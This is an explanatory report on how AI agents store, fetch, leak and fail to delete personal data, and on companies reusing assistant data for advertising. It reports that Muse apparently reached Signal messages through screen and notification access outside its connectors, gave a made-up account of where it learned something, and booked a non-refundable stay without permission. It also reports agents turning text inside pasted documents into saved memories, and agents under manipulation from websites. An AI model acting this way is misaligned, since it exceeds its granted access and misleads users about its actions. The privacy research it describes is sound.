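When OpenAI introduced saved memories in ChatGPT in 2024, deleting a conversation did not delete the memories that had come from it, which users had to delete separately. The design made sense, because people clear out old chats without wanting their assistant to forget that they are vegetarian. But a user who deleted the only conversation in which she had mentioned her epilepsy could easily think she had deleted the diagnosis too.

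Deleting a saved fact can leave other copies behind. The diagnosis may survive in a summary, an embedding, a lesson about appointment times or a backup. To remove every copy, the company has to know which entries came from which source. If nobody recorded that, it can either search for the remaining copies or delete broadly and lose useful memories. In small experiments, Lin and colleagues measured how much broad deletion reduces usefulness and how missing records of origin make copies harder to find.

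They also warn against judging whether a deletion worked by what the agent mentions. An agent that no longer brings up epilepsy may have lost the information, or its search may just have stopped returning it. A better test is to restore a backup or let the agent save new information, then check whether the fact comes back. A connector may also restore the fact without any test. If the referral letter is still in the woman's inbox, the agent can read it next month and save the diagnosis again. The survey covers 180 sources, but its direct evidence comes from controlled tests of memory systems, not from products in daily use.

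Making agent memory more reliable could make deletion harder. Orogat proposes that agents keep the former values of a fact along with their dates and sources, and that they "forget" by making old entries less prominent but still recoverable. This would fix the confusion over the project deadline, but it would also preserve a diagnosis long after the agent needed it. However, a company could use the same record of sources to find most of the copies, which it needs to do to delete the data properly.

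### How a connector reaches a mailbox

To connect an agent to her email, a user clicks "connect" beside the name of her mail provider. Most large services use OAuth, a standard that gives an app limited access to an account without giving it the password. Her browser opens the mail provider's own page, where she logs in and sees what the agent could do, such as read all her email. The data and actions listed there are the connector's permission scope.

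If she agrees, the mail provider sends the agent's company a one-time code, which the company exchanges for an access token. The token is a long string of characters, and whoever presents it can usually access whatever the scope covers. Access tokens often expire after about an hour, but the company commonly also receives a refresh token. It can use this to get new access tokens for months, including while she is asleep or after she has forgotten that she connected the account.

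The agent also needs a way to phrase its requests. Developers used to write a separate connector for each combination of agent and service, so ten agents and twenty services could need 200 connectors. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these requests, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. With a common format, each agent and each service needs only one adapter, or 30 in total. Connecting another service to an agent now takes little work, and easy access was one of the main causes of drift in the older systems.

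Under MCP, a program called a server connects the agent to the mailbox. The agent requests a list of the server's tools, which describes each tool and the inputs it needs. One tool might search the mailbox by keyword. The language model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, perhaps with the word "neurologist". The server then uses the access token to run the search and returns the matching emails as text, which goes into the model's context.

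That search could return the referral letter, an old bill and a message from the woman's brother about his own seizures. The agent needs only the letter, but the model would read all three.

Some connectors search the mailbox each time the user makes a request. Others copy the mail in advance and build an index of it, because searching an index is faster. This puts a second copy of the mail on the company's servers. Searching the mailbox for each request stores less data, but emails the agent opened may still remain in the chat transcript, technical logs or memory.

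The woman can disconnect the mailbox in the agent's settings or withdraw permission at her mail provider. Either way, the mail provider should stop accepting the tokens, at the latest when the current access token expires. The company keeps whatever it has already fetched until it deletes it, so a settings page can truthfully show "disconnected" while the agent still has an index of her old mail. Her mail provider cannot order the deletion or check that it happened.

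### A permission without a purpose

Google's permission scopes for Gmail distinguish reading mail from sending it, and full messages from headers such as the sender and date. None of them limits an app to one sender or one subject. Google Drive has a narrower scope that covers only the files a user picks for the app. Even that scope specifies only which files the app may open and what it may do with them, not the purpose.

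When a request arrives, the mail provider's computers can check which message it concerns and whether it is a request to read or to delete. They can't check the purpose, because that depends on what people and programs do with the message afterwards, on computers the provider doesn't control. A request to read the referral letter looks the same whether the agent is booking an appointment or building an advertising profile. In the version of MCP that Anthropic first published, a request contained the tool's name and its inputs, with no field for a reason. Flock's licence plate network did require police officers to type a reason, although they could type almost anything.

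Google's rules for developers limit what they may do with Gmail data and ban its use for advertising. This is a form of purpose limitation, and an app that breaks the rules can lose its access. But the rules are in a contract, and the access token itself does not enforce them.

Some newer agents offer narrower permissions. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for consumers, in September 2026. When Muse proposes an action, a component called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can separate reading from writing and can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. Limiting a permission to one task is close to specifying a purpose. The woman could let Muse read her mail only to book this appointment and only until tonight.

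The drawback is that someone has to grant all these permissions. Meta's executives told Axios that people asked to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex, so Muse asks mainly about sensitive actions. This compromise seems sensible, but it depends on the software recognising what is sensitive. Reading a letter is a routine, low-risk action for a mail connector, even when the letter contains a diagnosis.

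### When a fetched fact becomes a memory

Suppose a user gives an agent access to her mail until tonight so that it can make a booking. If the agent fetches a letter that mentions her epilepsy and its memory software saves "has epilepsy", the agent can use the diagnosis in any later task, even after its access expires. The connector's limits apply to the letter but not to the saved note. The connector and the memory software may each work as designed and still, together, turn a permission for one booking into a permanent addition to the agent's stored information about her.

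An agent can also combine data from different services without a shared identifier such as a Social Security number, because the user matches the records herself when she logs in to her mailbox, calendar and bank and connects them to one account.

An agent that saves a diagnosis in memory and brings it up in another context is acting more like a secretary than a mail program. Under contextual integrity, that new flow of information needs its own justification.

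The woman's brother has less control than she does, because her agent may save what he wrote to her about his seizures and he has no settings page where he could find or delete the entry. OpenAI faced this objection in August 2026, when it released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search the Messages app on a Mac. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who accepts that people have always been able to take screenshots of private messages, but sees a difference in letting "a third party inside the conversation". Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout told Fortune that calling the plugin spyware went a little too far, because it is off by default and the user has to grant access. These safeguards give the user control, but they don't give any to the people whose messages the plugin reads. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) raises the same concern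 about Muse, whose memory could fill up with details about its users' friends and relatives.

Refusing to use an agent gives people like the brother little protection. Suppose one person in twenty lets an agent read their messages, and he writes regularly to 50 people. If those people decide independently, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) that at least one of them uses an agent that can read something he has written.

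### Default settings in late 2026

The main assistants generally ask permission before connecting to a new data source, but they ask less consistently before keeping what they learn.

| Assistant | Off until the user agrees | On until the user changes it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT on a Mac | Reading and searching the Messages app | Asking for approval before sending a message |
| Gemini on Android | The link to WhatsApp | Storing the user's activity in Gemini |
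| Muse | Access to each connected app | Use of interactions to train Meta's models |

PhoneArena reports that the ChatGPT plugin can also summarise old conversations, and that ChatGPT may reply to people on its own if users turn off the approval step. EFF's guide to limiting AI access to private messages explains that Gemini stores everything a user does in it by default. In August 2025, Google also made Gemini remember past chats by default.

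Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that learns from conversations and gets "sharper along the way", so memory is a basic part of the product. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things and can choose whether it may only read their email or also send it. According to Fast Company Middle East, Meta says Muse does not share conversations, or the data on each user's virtual machine, with Meta's advertising systems. The virtual machine is a simulated computer in the cloud that holds one user's agent, data and passwords. It should keep different users' data apart, but it does not separate the kinds of data a single user has, such as medical letters and shopping records.

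A user decides once to connect an app, when she has a task in mind and is thinking about access. To limit what the agent keeps, she has to find a setting later, when nothing prompts her to look for it.

### Muse and private messages

About two weeks after Muse's launch, Jason Aten, a technology columnist at *Inc.* magazine, said it had read messages on his Mac without his permission. In his account, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, he was chatting with his podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse sent a notification suggesting that he turn the conversation into a column. It offered to do the research and pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday.

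Meta denied that this could have happened without his consent. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said Muse can read the Messages app only if the user has switched on both the Messages connector and Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that gives an app access to all the data on the machine. Aten said he had not enabled Full Disk Access (Nellis, 2026, *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data*).

Reece (2026), an independent developer, then tested part of Meta's claim. In *Muse privacy and trust*, he describes adding code to his own app to read the file where the Mac stores messages. The operating system blocked it. When he tried to reach the file through another program that did have Full Disk Access, the Mac displayed a warning that Aten would surely have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably doesn't read the message file without permission. He also noted that when Aten asked Muse how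 it knew about the conversation, it made up an explanation about reading his notifications. An agent's account of where it got information is therefore poor evidence of the actual source.

In November Reuters found another way that an agent can reach personal data. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) draws on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and wrote that she had "definitely" not given Muse access to other apps. Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to try to reproduce this.

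When testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it bypassed Meta's own connector tool and used permissions from its initial setup. On an Android phone, it read the messages through its access to notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility features, which are meant to help disabled people use their computers. The same requests failed on an iPhone, where, as Nellis explains, an app cannot by default reach another app's data.

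Signal's encryption worked as intended. It protects messages as they travel between devices, and Muse read them after the user's phone or computer had decrypted them.

Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents" and said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. According to Meta, Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm this on a separate settings screen (Ma, 2026, *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*). Meta also told Fortune that users opt in to notification access on Android and that this access is not specific to Muse. However, an employee had written in an internal post that notification access was on by default. Meta added that its staff use different versions of Muse from the public, which may account for some of the disagreement.

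Even if Meta is right about every screen, someone who allows screen recording so that an agent can fill in forms has not obviously agreed to let it use that capability to read her sister's messages. Under the American committee's 1973 test, her agreement depends on what she reasonably understood. She could not have learned of this use from the list of connectors in Muse's settings either, because Muse read the messages without using a connector.

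The Mac test also weakens Stone's earlier defence. Reece had examined one way to get Aten's messages, through the stored file, but reading them off the screen would not require Full Disk Access. Nobody has shown that Muse read Aten's messages this way, but Reece's test doesn't rule it out.

Other complaints in the internal posts are harder to assess. During a chat about fishing, Muse told one employee the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Roberts said many such messages were hallucinations, invented by the model. Ma treats this as confirmed, while Paul writes that Reuters could not establish whether the data were real. Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, mentions another post about Muse booking a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

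Apple responded to the first complaints in October by announcing that users would have to take a "very explicit" step before giving an app access to the whole disk. By mid-November it had changed its operating system to give people more control over agents' use of data. Such changes make people less likely to grant broad access by accident, but they don't affect what an agent does with access the user meant to give.

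A member of Meta's Superintelligence team suggested to colleagues that Muse invented the messages because its built-in prompts push it to engage users between sessions, and it seemed to be making up things to talk about. The user had not asked for the reminder about the sister's message either, although that message was real. When a user asks an agent to book an appointment, anyone can ask whether it needed to read a particular letter to do so, but when the agent starts the conversation, there is no request by which to judge what it read.

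## What audits find agents store, reveal and fail to delete

Muse's users could report the messages it showed them, but they couldn't check what it had stored or where a message came from. Researchers can get around this by opening an account for a fictional person, giving the agent facts about her and later testing which ones it reveals. If the facts are unusual enough, the agent could hardly have got them from anywhere else.

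*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) used this method in June and July 2026 on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. The researchers invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, from a name and a credit card number to surgery dates and drug use. The values were plausible but rare, such as an uncommon chronic illness in a young adult.

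Each fictional person then disclosed the attributes in about 13 ordinary-looking chats, for example while asking for help with an email or a budget, and never asked the agent to remember anything. In a second set of accounts, the person pasted in text containing the same kinds of facts along with words such as "remember". A real user could easily do this by pasting a letter from her clinic that asks her to remember her appointment.

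To find out what an agent had stored, the researchers looked at the list of memories in its settings, asked it what it remembered, and then asked about each attribute by name. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that the agent could complete only by using the attribute. They ran these checks with memory fully on, then with the chats deleted, and then with both chats and memories deleted. The audit took about 3,800 sessions.

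### Stored facts that users could not see

The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that turned up after the researchers deleted the ordinary chats but kept the saved memories.

| Agent | Visible in settings | Recovered by asking about each attribute | Found by any of the three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 81% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 40% |
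| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 34% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 31% |

ChatGPT stored 91% of the health attributes. Claude stored the fewest attributes overall but kept every financial one, so a low total doesn't mean an agent avoids sensitive subjects.

On average, users could see about 21% of the attributes in their settings, while specific questions recovered about 42%. The gap averaged 21 points but varied widely by product. Claude had no gap. Copilot and Gemini showed nothing in their settings, so everything the questions recovered counts towards their gap. Some of the hidden material may have been chat history that the companies had not finished deleting, rather than a separate hidden memory. In either case, a user who wants to remove a hidden diagnosis can't find it in her settings.

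Asking an agent what it remembers is not a reliable substitute for checking the list. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT in general terms what it remembered, it gave only 31% of the attributes. Copilot denied having one person's date of birth when asked directly, then revealed it when prompted indirectly. Replika never gave a legal name when asked directly, but did so in 75% of attempts with two of the indirect prompts.

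The pasted text made most agents store more. Copilot's total rose from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%, although Replika's fell from 59% to 47%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, after the ordinary chats, but it stored half of them when the pasted text contained a cue to remember. The agents that stored more had apparently treated a word in a pasted document as an instruction from the user. Filters that block identity numbers would not have helped much, because many of the additional facts concerned health, sexuality and painful events.

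### Memories from real accounts

Tests with invented people can show what an agent is able to store, but not what it stores about actual users. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed ChatGPT data that 80 people had obtained under the GDPR and donated, in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The data from 65 of these people contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without the user asking.

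To count requests, the researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save", and found only 84. The search may have missed some requests, because the phrases they list are English and 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages. But it would need to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that users seldom decide what ChatGPT saves.

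The figure doesn't show that users objected. OpenAI discloses on its help page that ChatGPT may save useful details on its own. But OpenAI also says it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants. About 7% of all entries (roughly 143) contained data that the GDPR treats as specially sensitive, including health, religion and sexual orientation. Even if all 84 requests had concerned such data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these entries unasked. The count is approximate because a language model sorted the entries, and its labels matched those of human readers only 74% of the time.

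The study also reports that 28% of the entries contained personal data. Under the GDPR the share is surely higher, because the law covers any information about an identifiable person and ChatGPT stores every entry under somebody's account. The 28% is better read as the share of entries that would reveal something personal even if they weren't linked to an account.

About half of the entries described the user's state of mind, mostly wishes and goals. One recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. An advertiser or employer could find such an entry more useful than a date of birth, and a filter that looks for identity numbers would miss it.

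A second automated check rated 77% of entries as directly stated in the conversation or paraphrased from it, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but the same reasoning could lead an agent to record that a user has a seizure disorder when she asked about seizure medicines for her brother.

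Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on about 36 questions, human readers judged that roughly nine in ten rewrites remained useful. The tool can't help when the answer depends on personal details, as when someone with epilepsy asks whether a new medicine is safe for them.

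### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted the chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The leakage rate below is the share of answers that gave the correct value of the attribute. The last column averages the rates for direct questions and indirect prompts across both sets of accounts.

| Agent | Direct questions, ordinary chats | Direct questions, pasted text | Average of all prompts |
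|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

In the accounts with ordinary chats, deleting the saved memories as well as the chats reduced leakage on direct questions only from 35.0% to 26.7% for ChatGPT and from 24.8% to 23.8% for Copilot. In the accounts with pasted text, however, Copilot's leakage fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Copilot's delete button was the same in both sets of accounts, so something else probably affected the result, perhaps how quickly each deletion took effect.

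The companies warn that deletion takes time. According to OpenAI's help page, quoted in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from them for deletion within 30 days. A 48-hour wait is therefore too short to distinguish a slow deletion from a failed one. Repeating the questions after five weeks would help show which had occurred.

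Still, an agent can stop using deleted data before the company has cleared it from its servers. A debugging log shouldn't feed into ChatGPT's answers. A user who deletes her diagnosis could reasonably accept a backup existing for another month, but she would expect the agent to stop mentioning the diagnosis immediately.

Users can also miss a copy when they try to delete a fact. According to the help page, removing a fact completely means deleting every source that contains it, including archived chats, uploaded files and the memory summary, and disconnecting any app that may hold it. The "Delete and turn off memory" option leaves past chats in place, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

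### Could the agents have been guessing?

An agent that no longer has a fact can still guess it correctly. Jarin and colleagues chose rare values, which makes a correct guess very unlikely for a passport number or an unusual illness, but many of the 83 attributes, such as gender, relationship status or how often someone drinks, have only a few possible values. If 20 of the attributes had three likely answers each and the agent guessed at all of them, it would get about seven right, for a leakage rate of 8%, as high as Gemini's worst result in the table.

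The best check would be a control account that had never received the facts, so that the researchers could measure how often ChatGPT guessed correctly and subtract those answers. They report no such control. In the pasted-text accounts, what ChatGPT revealed after deletion was mainly sexual orientation, relationship status, alcohol use and household details, all of which it could sometimes guess. In the accounts with ordinary chats, though, it also revealed a history of ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B work visa, which it is unlikely to have guessed.

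The language model GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer contained the right value, and it agreed with human readers on 99% of 500 sample answers. But the 1% error rate is larger than Claude's 0.6% leak rate after ordinary chats. For Claude, the claim that all five agents leaked after deletion therefore depends mostly on the pasted-text accounts.

The audit's evidence is enough to conclude that ChatGPT, Copilot and Replika sometimes reveal facts that a user has tried to delete, but not to rank the five products. The audit used only two invented people, so unusual results from one account could change an agent's position in the table. Gemini's option to delete all memories was also unavailable during the audit, so the researchers could delete only its chat history.

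### Emails that contained stored facts

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored facts could reach other people. They used Gemini because it was the only one of the five that sent emails by itself in their tests. They counted a fact as leaked if it appeared in the delivered email but nowhere in the current session, and so must have come from memory.

Gemini's leakage rate was 31.9%. Over repeated attempts, 59 of the 83 attributes (71%) reached the recipient at least once. They included a home address, a mother's maiden name, a student visa and a procedure after a miscarriage. Gemini leaked only 10% of identifiers.

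These figures come from accounts with memory fully on and pasted text that contained cues to remember. Gemini's 31.9% result shows that facts a user mentioned in one chat can leave the company's systems in an email to somebody else. It doesn't measure how often Gemini's everyday emails contain secrets, because the researchers assumed prompts that were hostile or that triggered the leak by accident.

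### Wrong person, wrong task, wrong user of the data

A stored diagnosis can be misused in several ways. The agent might tell the wrong person, for example by mentioning the woman's epilepsy in an email to her manager. It might use the diagnosis in the wrong task without revealing it to anyone, perhaps by leaving driving holidays out of her search results. Or the company that runs the agent might use the diagnosis for its own purposes, such as advertising or training a model.

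Researchers can test whether an agent discloses data to the wrong person or uses it in the wrong task, because both affect what the agent writes or does. Reuse by the company happens on its own servers and may not show in any answer. The tests below therefore cover only the agent's behaviour, and an agent could pass all of them while its company sold advertising based on the same memories.

Most of these tests rely on contextual integrity, so they judge each disclosure by the norms of its setting. A tester gives a language model an invented person's data and a task that involves writing a message to a particular recipient. The tester decides beforehand which facts the message needs and which it must leave out. Testers have to count how many facts of each kind the message includes, because a model could avoid every leak by writing nothing.

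### Models that know the rule and break it

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, compared models' answers to questions about privacy with their actions. They collected 493 situations in which passing on a fact would break a norm, and described each using the five parameters of contextual integrity. In one, John asks an agent to help him email his manager, and the agent finds in his calendar that he is talking to other companies about a new job.

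When asked whether sharing such information was acceptable, GPT-4 correctly said no 98% of the time. When it acted as the agent in the same situations, it leaked the information in 26% of them. Claude 3 Sonnet answered almost every question correctly but leaked in 38%. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's answers to such questions as evidence that it will keep information private.

In *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), agents also leaked irrelevant private facts in 12% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. The 246 tasks ran on working copies of a real discussion forum, online shop and site for software developers. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code after reading a conversation that also mentioned another colleague's coming absence. It approved the code and wrote about the absence in its public comment.

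Persistent memory makes the test harder because the model has many more facts to sort. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models profiles of ten invented people, each with about 147 remembered facts, and asked the models to write messages to landlords, doctors, lenders and others. A typical message needed about seven of the facts and had to leave out about 84. For example, one man's mild hypertension belonged in a message to his doctor but not in one to his financial adviser.

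They counted a fact as violated if the model revealed it even once where it should not have, over all the tasks and five attempts at each.

| Model | Facts revealed at least once where they should not be | Necessary facts shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

This measure suits memory because revealing a secret once is enough to expose it. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a fact in each message, the chance that it reveals the fact at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which rises quickly with use. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the protected facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Five independent rounds of 40 tasks would then reveal about 40% (1 − 0.904^5). The actual figure was 25%, so GPT-5 often leaked the same facts again, but it also leaked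 new ones when identical requests were repeated.

The models usually picked the right subject but not the right details. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14% of those it didn't need. In another case, a model told an emergency room about a withheld work bonus.

The test partly measures whether other models agree with GPT-5, because GPT-5 decided which facts were appropriate by answering as three kinds of people with different attitudes to privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many of the remembered facts make sense only when read together, and that a large share of the labels are missing. Some are missing deliberately, because Mireshghallah and colleagues left a fact unlabelled when the three imagined people disagreed. This makes the remaining cases fairer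 but removes the hard ones, such as whether the woman's agent may mention her brother's seizures to her neurologist.

### Newer agents

More capable models do not necessarily leak less information. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents in June 2026 on 117 everyday requests involving a calendar, messages, to-do lists and other personal apps. Twelve agents leaked something inappropriate in more than half the cases, and the average leak rate was 68%.

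Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information most often, in 97% of cases, and also leaked most often, in 98%. Claude Opus 4.7 included it in 81% and leaked in 14%, which suggests that an agent can be useful without leaking often. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 19%, partly because it declined 42% of the requests. It leaked in 32% of the requests it attempted.

Even the most careful agent made simple mistakes. In a run where Claude Opus 4.7 operated the apps itself, a user asked it to send the remaining items on a to-do list to a colleague, Nora. It sent all 12, including those about the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. A person would probably have realised that Nora was asking about work.

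Goel and Gurevych generated their cases with a search that favoured requests on which other models had completed the task and leaked, so these percentages don't estimate how often agents leak in everyday use. The comparison between agents is more informative than the average.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) studied longer exchanges in which one model held private information and another tried to get it. The models shared the information with people who were entitled to it, but also with people who were not. A test based on a single message would miss disclosures that happen only after repeated requests.

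When an agent uses stored data in the wrong task, the misuse is harder to spot if no secret gets out. *BenchPreS* tests whether models apply a user's stored preferences where they don't belong. For example, someone who likes jokes in chats with her agent might not want one in a letter to the tax office. The models that followed preferences most closely also misapplied them more, so training agents to personalize their responses more could make this problem worse.

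Most tests also look only for facts that the agent states. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can work out a secret from a model's harmless-looking answers because the secret influences them. With Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker recovered a complete four-digit number 82% of the time.

### Does telling the agent to be careful work?

In 2024, Shao and colleagues found that adding an instruction to protect privacy reduced GPT-4's leakage only from 26% to 25%. In 2025, Zharmagambetov and colleagues used an instruction that also made the model reason about privacy before acting, which reduced leaks significantly with little loss in completed tasks. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that stricter instructions made GPT-5 reveal fewer inappropriate facts but also fewer necessary ones, so it seemed to be simply sharing less overall.

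The most encouraging results come from Goel and Gurevych, who tested three instructions on three models. The first was to use only what the task required, the second was a short list of privacy criteria, and the third was to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing. Among the requests the agents attempted, average leakage fell from 52% to between 16% and 19%, and the agents included the required information more often.

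The difference from the GPT-5 result may come from the tasks, since picking the work items from a to-do list is easier than choosing seven facts out of 147. The search for difficult cases had also selected requests on which models leaked without any special instruction, so an instruction had plenty of room to help. These results justify adding such an instruction to every agent, since doing so takes almost no effort, but an agent that still leaks in one attempted request out of six needs other protection as well.

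Instructions also don't change what an agent can access. *GapLeak* (2026) studied web agents that lacked information they needed for a task. The agents looked for it in more sensitive sources that they were not supposed to use, and manipulated websites then got them to disclose what they had found. Telling the agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the leaks and made the agents fail more tasks. The referral letter in a user's connected mailbox is therefore at risk as long as the agent can open it, whatever its instructions.

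### Training for discretion

Companies can also train a model to judge what to disclose. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that has the model reason about a situation, then rewards it for sharing what the task needs and withholding the rest. Training on about 700 invented examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on the human-checked PrivacyLens cases, while the model stayed useful. Since the method needs so little data, the cost of training is not a good reason to leave an agent prone to inappropriate disclosure.

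Other training can undo the improvement. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful, even on harmless data, can damage its judgement about what to share from memory. In its example, the model volunteers details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A possible reason, suggested by Mireshghallah and colleagues, is that a model can score highly for helpfulness by sharing everything it has. A company that fine-tunes its agent every few weeks would therefore have to repeat the privacy tests each time, even when the update has nothing to do with privacy.

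## New uses of assistant data, and how far the historical pattern applies

Evidence of whether a company reuses a diagnosis stored by its agent comes from privacy policies, court files and regulators, since tests of the agent's discretion can't show this. The evidence varies in strength. A new clause in a privacy policy, for example, shows what a company allows itself to do, but not how often it does it. Some uses were planned but never carried out, and others are possible but have no documented case.

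### Advertising

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may see ads for hiking boots. Meta excluded conversations about health, religion, politics and several other sensitive subjects, and the change did not initially apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta says it keeps conversations with Muse separate from advertising.

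Google has twice changed how it uses the contents of Gmail. It scanned Gmail to choose ads until 2017, when it promised that consumer inboxes "will not be used or scanned for any ads personalization". It repeated the promise in 2021, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). In January 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, which lets its search engine and its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email and photos. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* presented the search version as an optional experiment for paying US subscribers, but by March it was available to all US users.

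Until Google amended its privacy policy on 16 October, it ruled out personalised ads based on Drive, Gmail or Photos. The new policy no longer rules them out for people who let Google's ad-supported products, such as Search, draw on their email, files or photos. Ghedin (2026) compares the old and new wording in *Blink and you missed it*.

In its defence, Google says that connecting the apps is optional and that it will not base ads directly on the inbox or the photo library. The word "directly" leaves room for ads based on derived data. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026) quotes Google's help page, where the company says that Search may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from email and photos to personalise results, and that "That same info may be used to show you ads". Google also says it doesn't personalise ads by health, race, religion or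 sexual orientation. That should keep the woman's epilepsy out of ad targeting if the software recognises the data as health information, but it could easily classify a hotel booking next to a neurology clinic as ordinary travel.

A user who connected her mailbox in March probably wanted better restaurant suggestions. Since October, the same connection has also allowed her data to be used for advertising. She can disconnect the mailbox, but Sood (2026) warns in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that information already saved in her search history may remain.

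The start of this use is hard to date. Before the policy changed, Fast Company Middle East had pointed out that AI answers drawn from email entered a search history that Google already used for ads. In May, Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* still contained the unconditional promise, but by June the exception was in its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*. Google disclosed each piece, but a user would have needed to compare several pages over several months to see that the promise had changed. This comes close to function creep as Koops defines it.

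OpenAI announced its change more plainly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a last resort in 2024. On 9 February 2026, the company began testing ads below ChatGPT's answers in the US, for adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. From the start, it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By August, the ads had reached Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and now accepted some health and finance advertisers. OpenAI still keeps ads away from conversations about personal health.

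If a user has switched on both memory and ad personalisation, OpenAI may use her memories and recent chats to choose an ad, according to *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't explain there whether a remembered diagnosis can influence an ad beside a chat about holidays. Its list of advertising signals omits connected apps but includes the current chat with its "personalized model responses". If ChatGPT finds a hotel booking in her email and mentions it in an answer, the booking becomes part of the chat and could influence the next ad, though OpenAI has not said that it uses bookings this way.

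OpenAI stresses that advertisers never see chats or memories, which protects users against leaks. But a drug company could still reach people with a particular diagnosis if OpenAI used their chats or memories to choose who sees the company's ad.

*ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that advertisers can also use contact details to target particular people in ChatGPT. An advertiser uploads its own list, and OpenAI matches it to ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI replied, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), that a list needs at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target the people on it, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. Unless OpenAI's rules or checks stopped it, a drug company with a big enough mailing list of people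 with epilepsy could show them ads in ChatGPT even if they had never mentioned the condition there. Email addresses would link the company's records to ChatGPT accounts, as Social Security numbers linked records for American agencies.

Users in the EU have more protection for now. OpenAI does not yet offer personalised ads there, and its European policy requires consent for ads based on past chats (Cornelißen, 2026, *ChatGPT-Werbung*). Users who decline get ads based on the current topic, their general location and their device type (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*). Free users can also avoid all ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

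Google says it doesn't use chats in the Gemini app for ads, but BGR's *Your Google Gemini Data Is Being Used For A Lot More* is somewhat sceptical of this claim. The table gives each company's own account of its products.

| Product | What can feed personalised ads | What the company rules out |
|---|---|---|
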